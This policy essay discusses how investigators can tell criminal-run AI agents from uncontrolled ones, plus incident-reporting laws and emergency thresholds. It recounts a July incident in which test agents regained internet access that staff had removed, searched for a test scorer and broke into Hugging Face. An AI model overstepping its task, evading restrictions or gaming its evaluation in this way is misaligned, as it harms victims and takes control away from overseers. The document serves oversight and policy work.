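An alarm with a 1.8% chance of being real can still justify a cheap precaution. If isolating a server costs $10,000, doing so after every alarm is worthwhile when it prevents more than about $565,000 of damage in each real case. The same chance could not justify shutting down a country's networks. The FBI's advice follows this logic, as it wants organisations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate systems automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards (Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

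### Was anyone directing the agent?

According to Constantin, the FBI lists several signs of an AI-driven attack: the attacker makes decisions faster than a person could, quickly changes requests that fail, and may create several accounts within seconds. These signs help distinguish software from a person at a keyboard, but a criminal's agent and an uncontrolled agent would both show them.

Technical traces can also mislead. The FBI published 102 internet addresses linked to the attacks but warned that cloud providers reassign addresses, so an innocent customer may now be using one. Attackers can relabel their software to look like an authorised security check. Johnson adds that hackers increasingly build new tools for each attack, which makes it harder to recognise a group by its tools.

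Investigators would do better to look for an operator, starting with the computers that run the agent. Somebody usually owns or pays for them and may be able to confirm whether the agent is theirs. AI companies can search their logs for the victim's name and stolen credentials. In July, matching credentials connected OpenAI's agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

An agent's instructions would be stronger evidence. A request to rob a particular bank points to a criminal, while an ordinary work assignment suggests that the agent exceeded its task. Investigators can rarely recover these instructions. Sophos could examine the software behind one AI-assisted case only because the attackers had left it on a device, and it believes AI assistance is invisible in the data from many other incidents.

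The agent's goal can also provide clues. The July agents searched for information about a test scorer, which would be worthless to most thieves. A ransom demand suggests a criminal, especially if someone later converts the payment to cash. The lack of a demand is much weaker evidence, because spies and saboteurs may not want money.

AI companies can see the requests made to their own models, but these are becoming less informative. Anthropic has found that it can identify the most dangerous users by the techniques they ask for. It expects this to become harder as those techniques spread. It then expects to rely more on another sign, the software that users build around a model to chain the stages of an attack.

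Investigators need to establish both who launched an agent and whether anyone can still stop it, because a criminal might launch an agent and then lose access to it. A suspect who claims to be in control could demonstrate this by shutting the agent down. If it keeps running, responders should treat it as uncontrolled, no matter who launched it.

Governments have been slow to build this capacity. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (February 2026) pointed out that the US government had no systematic way to tell whether an attack relied on new AI capabilities or conventional methods. It is even harder to tell whether an agent is uncontrolled or run by criminals.

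### What companies must report

California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Stix and colleagues note that these incidents include loss of control. But the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

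The July attack injured nobody, so it would not qualify under that provision. Another provision covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The July agents were taking a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception, so lawyers could argue about whether this second provision applies.

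The EU's voluntary code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. Developers have two days to report serious harm to critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

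The deadlines run from the day a developer learns that its model was involved, so OpenAI could have waited until 25 July, two weeks after the break-in began, and still met the five-day rule. It announced its role on 21 July, so faster detection would have made more difference than faster reporting rules.

Official reports may also stay confidential, so the public depends partly on independent trackers. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) is a live dashboard of incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments or acted without authorisation. It sorts them by company, agent and technique, which could help reveal patterns across developers. But such a tracker can include only incidents that somebody has made public, and a batch of old cases released on one day can look like a sudden outbreak. To measure growth, analysts should count incidents by the date they began rather than the date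 of disclosure.

### No agreed threshold for an emergency

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found no consensus on the best warning signs, and inconsistent approaches to escalation in AI companies' safety policies. The Institute for Security and Technology later published warning levels, but their definitions overlap, which would make them hard to use as a trigger.

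Setting a threshold too low also causes problems. Stix and colleagues warn that vague definitions could encourage people to raise false alarms over minor incidents and make others sceptical of the danger as a whole. A threshold based on damage would avoid many false alarms, but responders would have to wait until much of the damage had been done.

A threshold based on control could work earlier. For example, an AI company might have to alert the authorities and pause its tests whenever an agent regained access that staff had deliberately removed. Few innocent mistakes would trigger this rule, and nobody would have to guess the agent's motives. In July, the rule would have applied when OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet, three days before the break-in. But OpenAI did not notice at the time, so the rule would have worked only with better monitoring.
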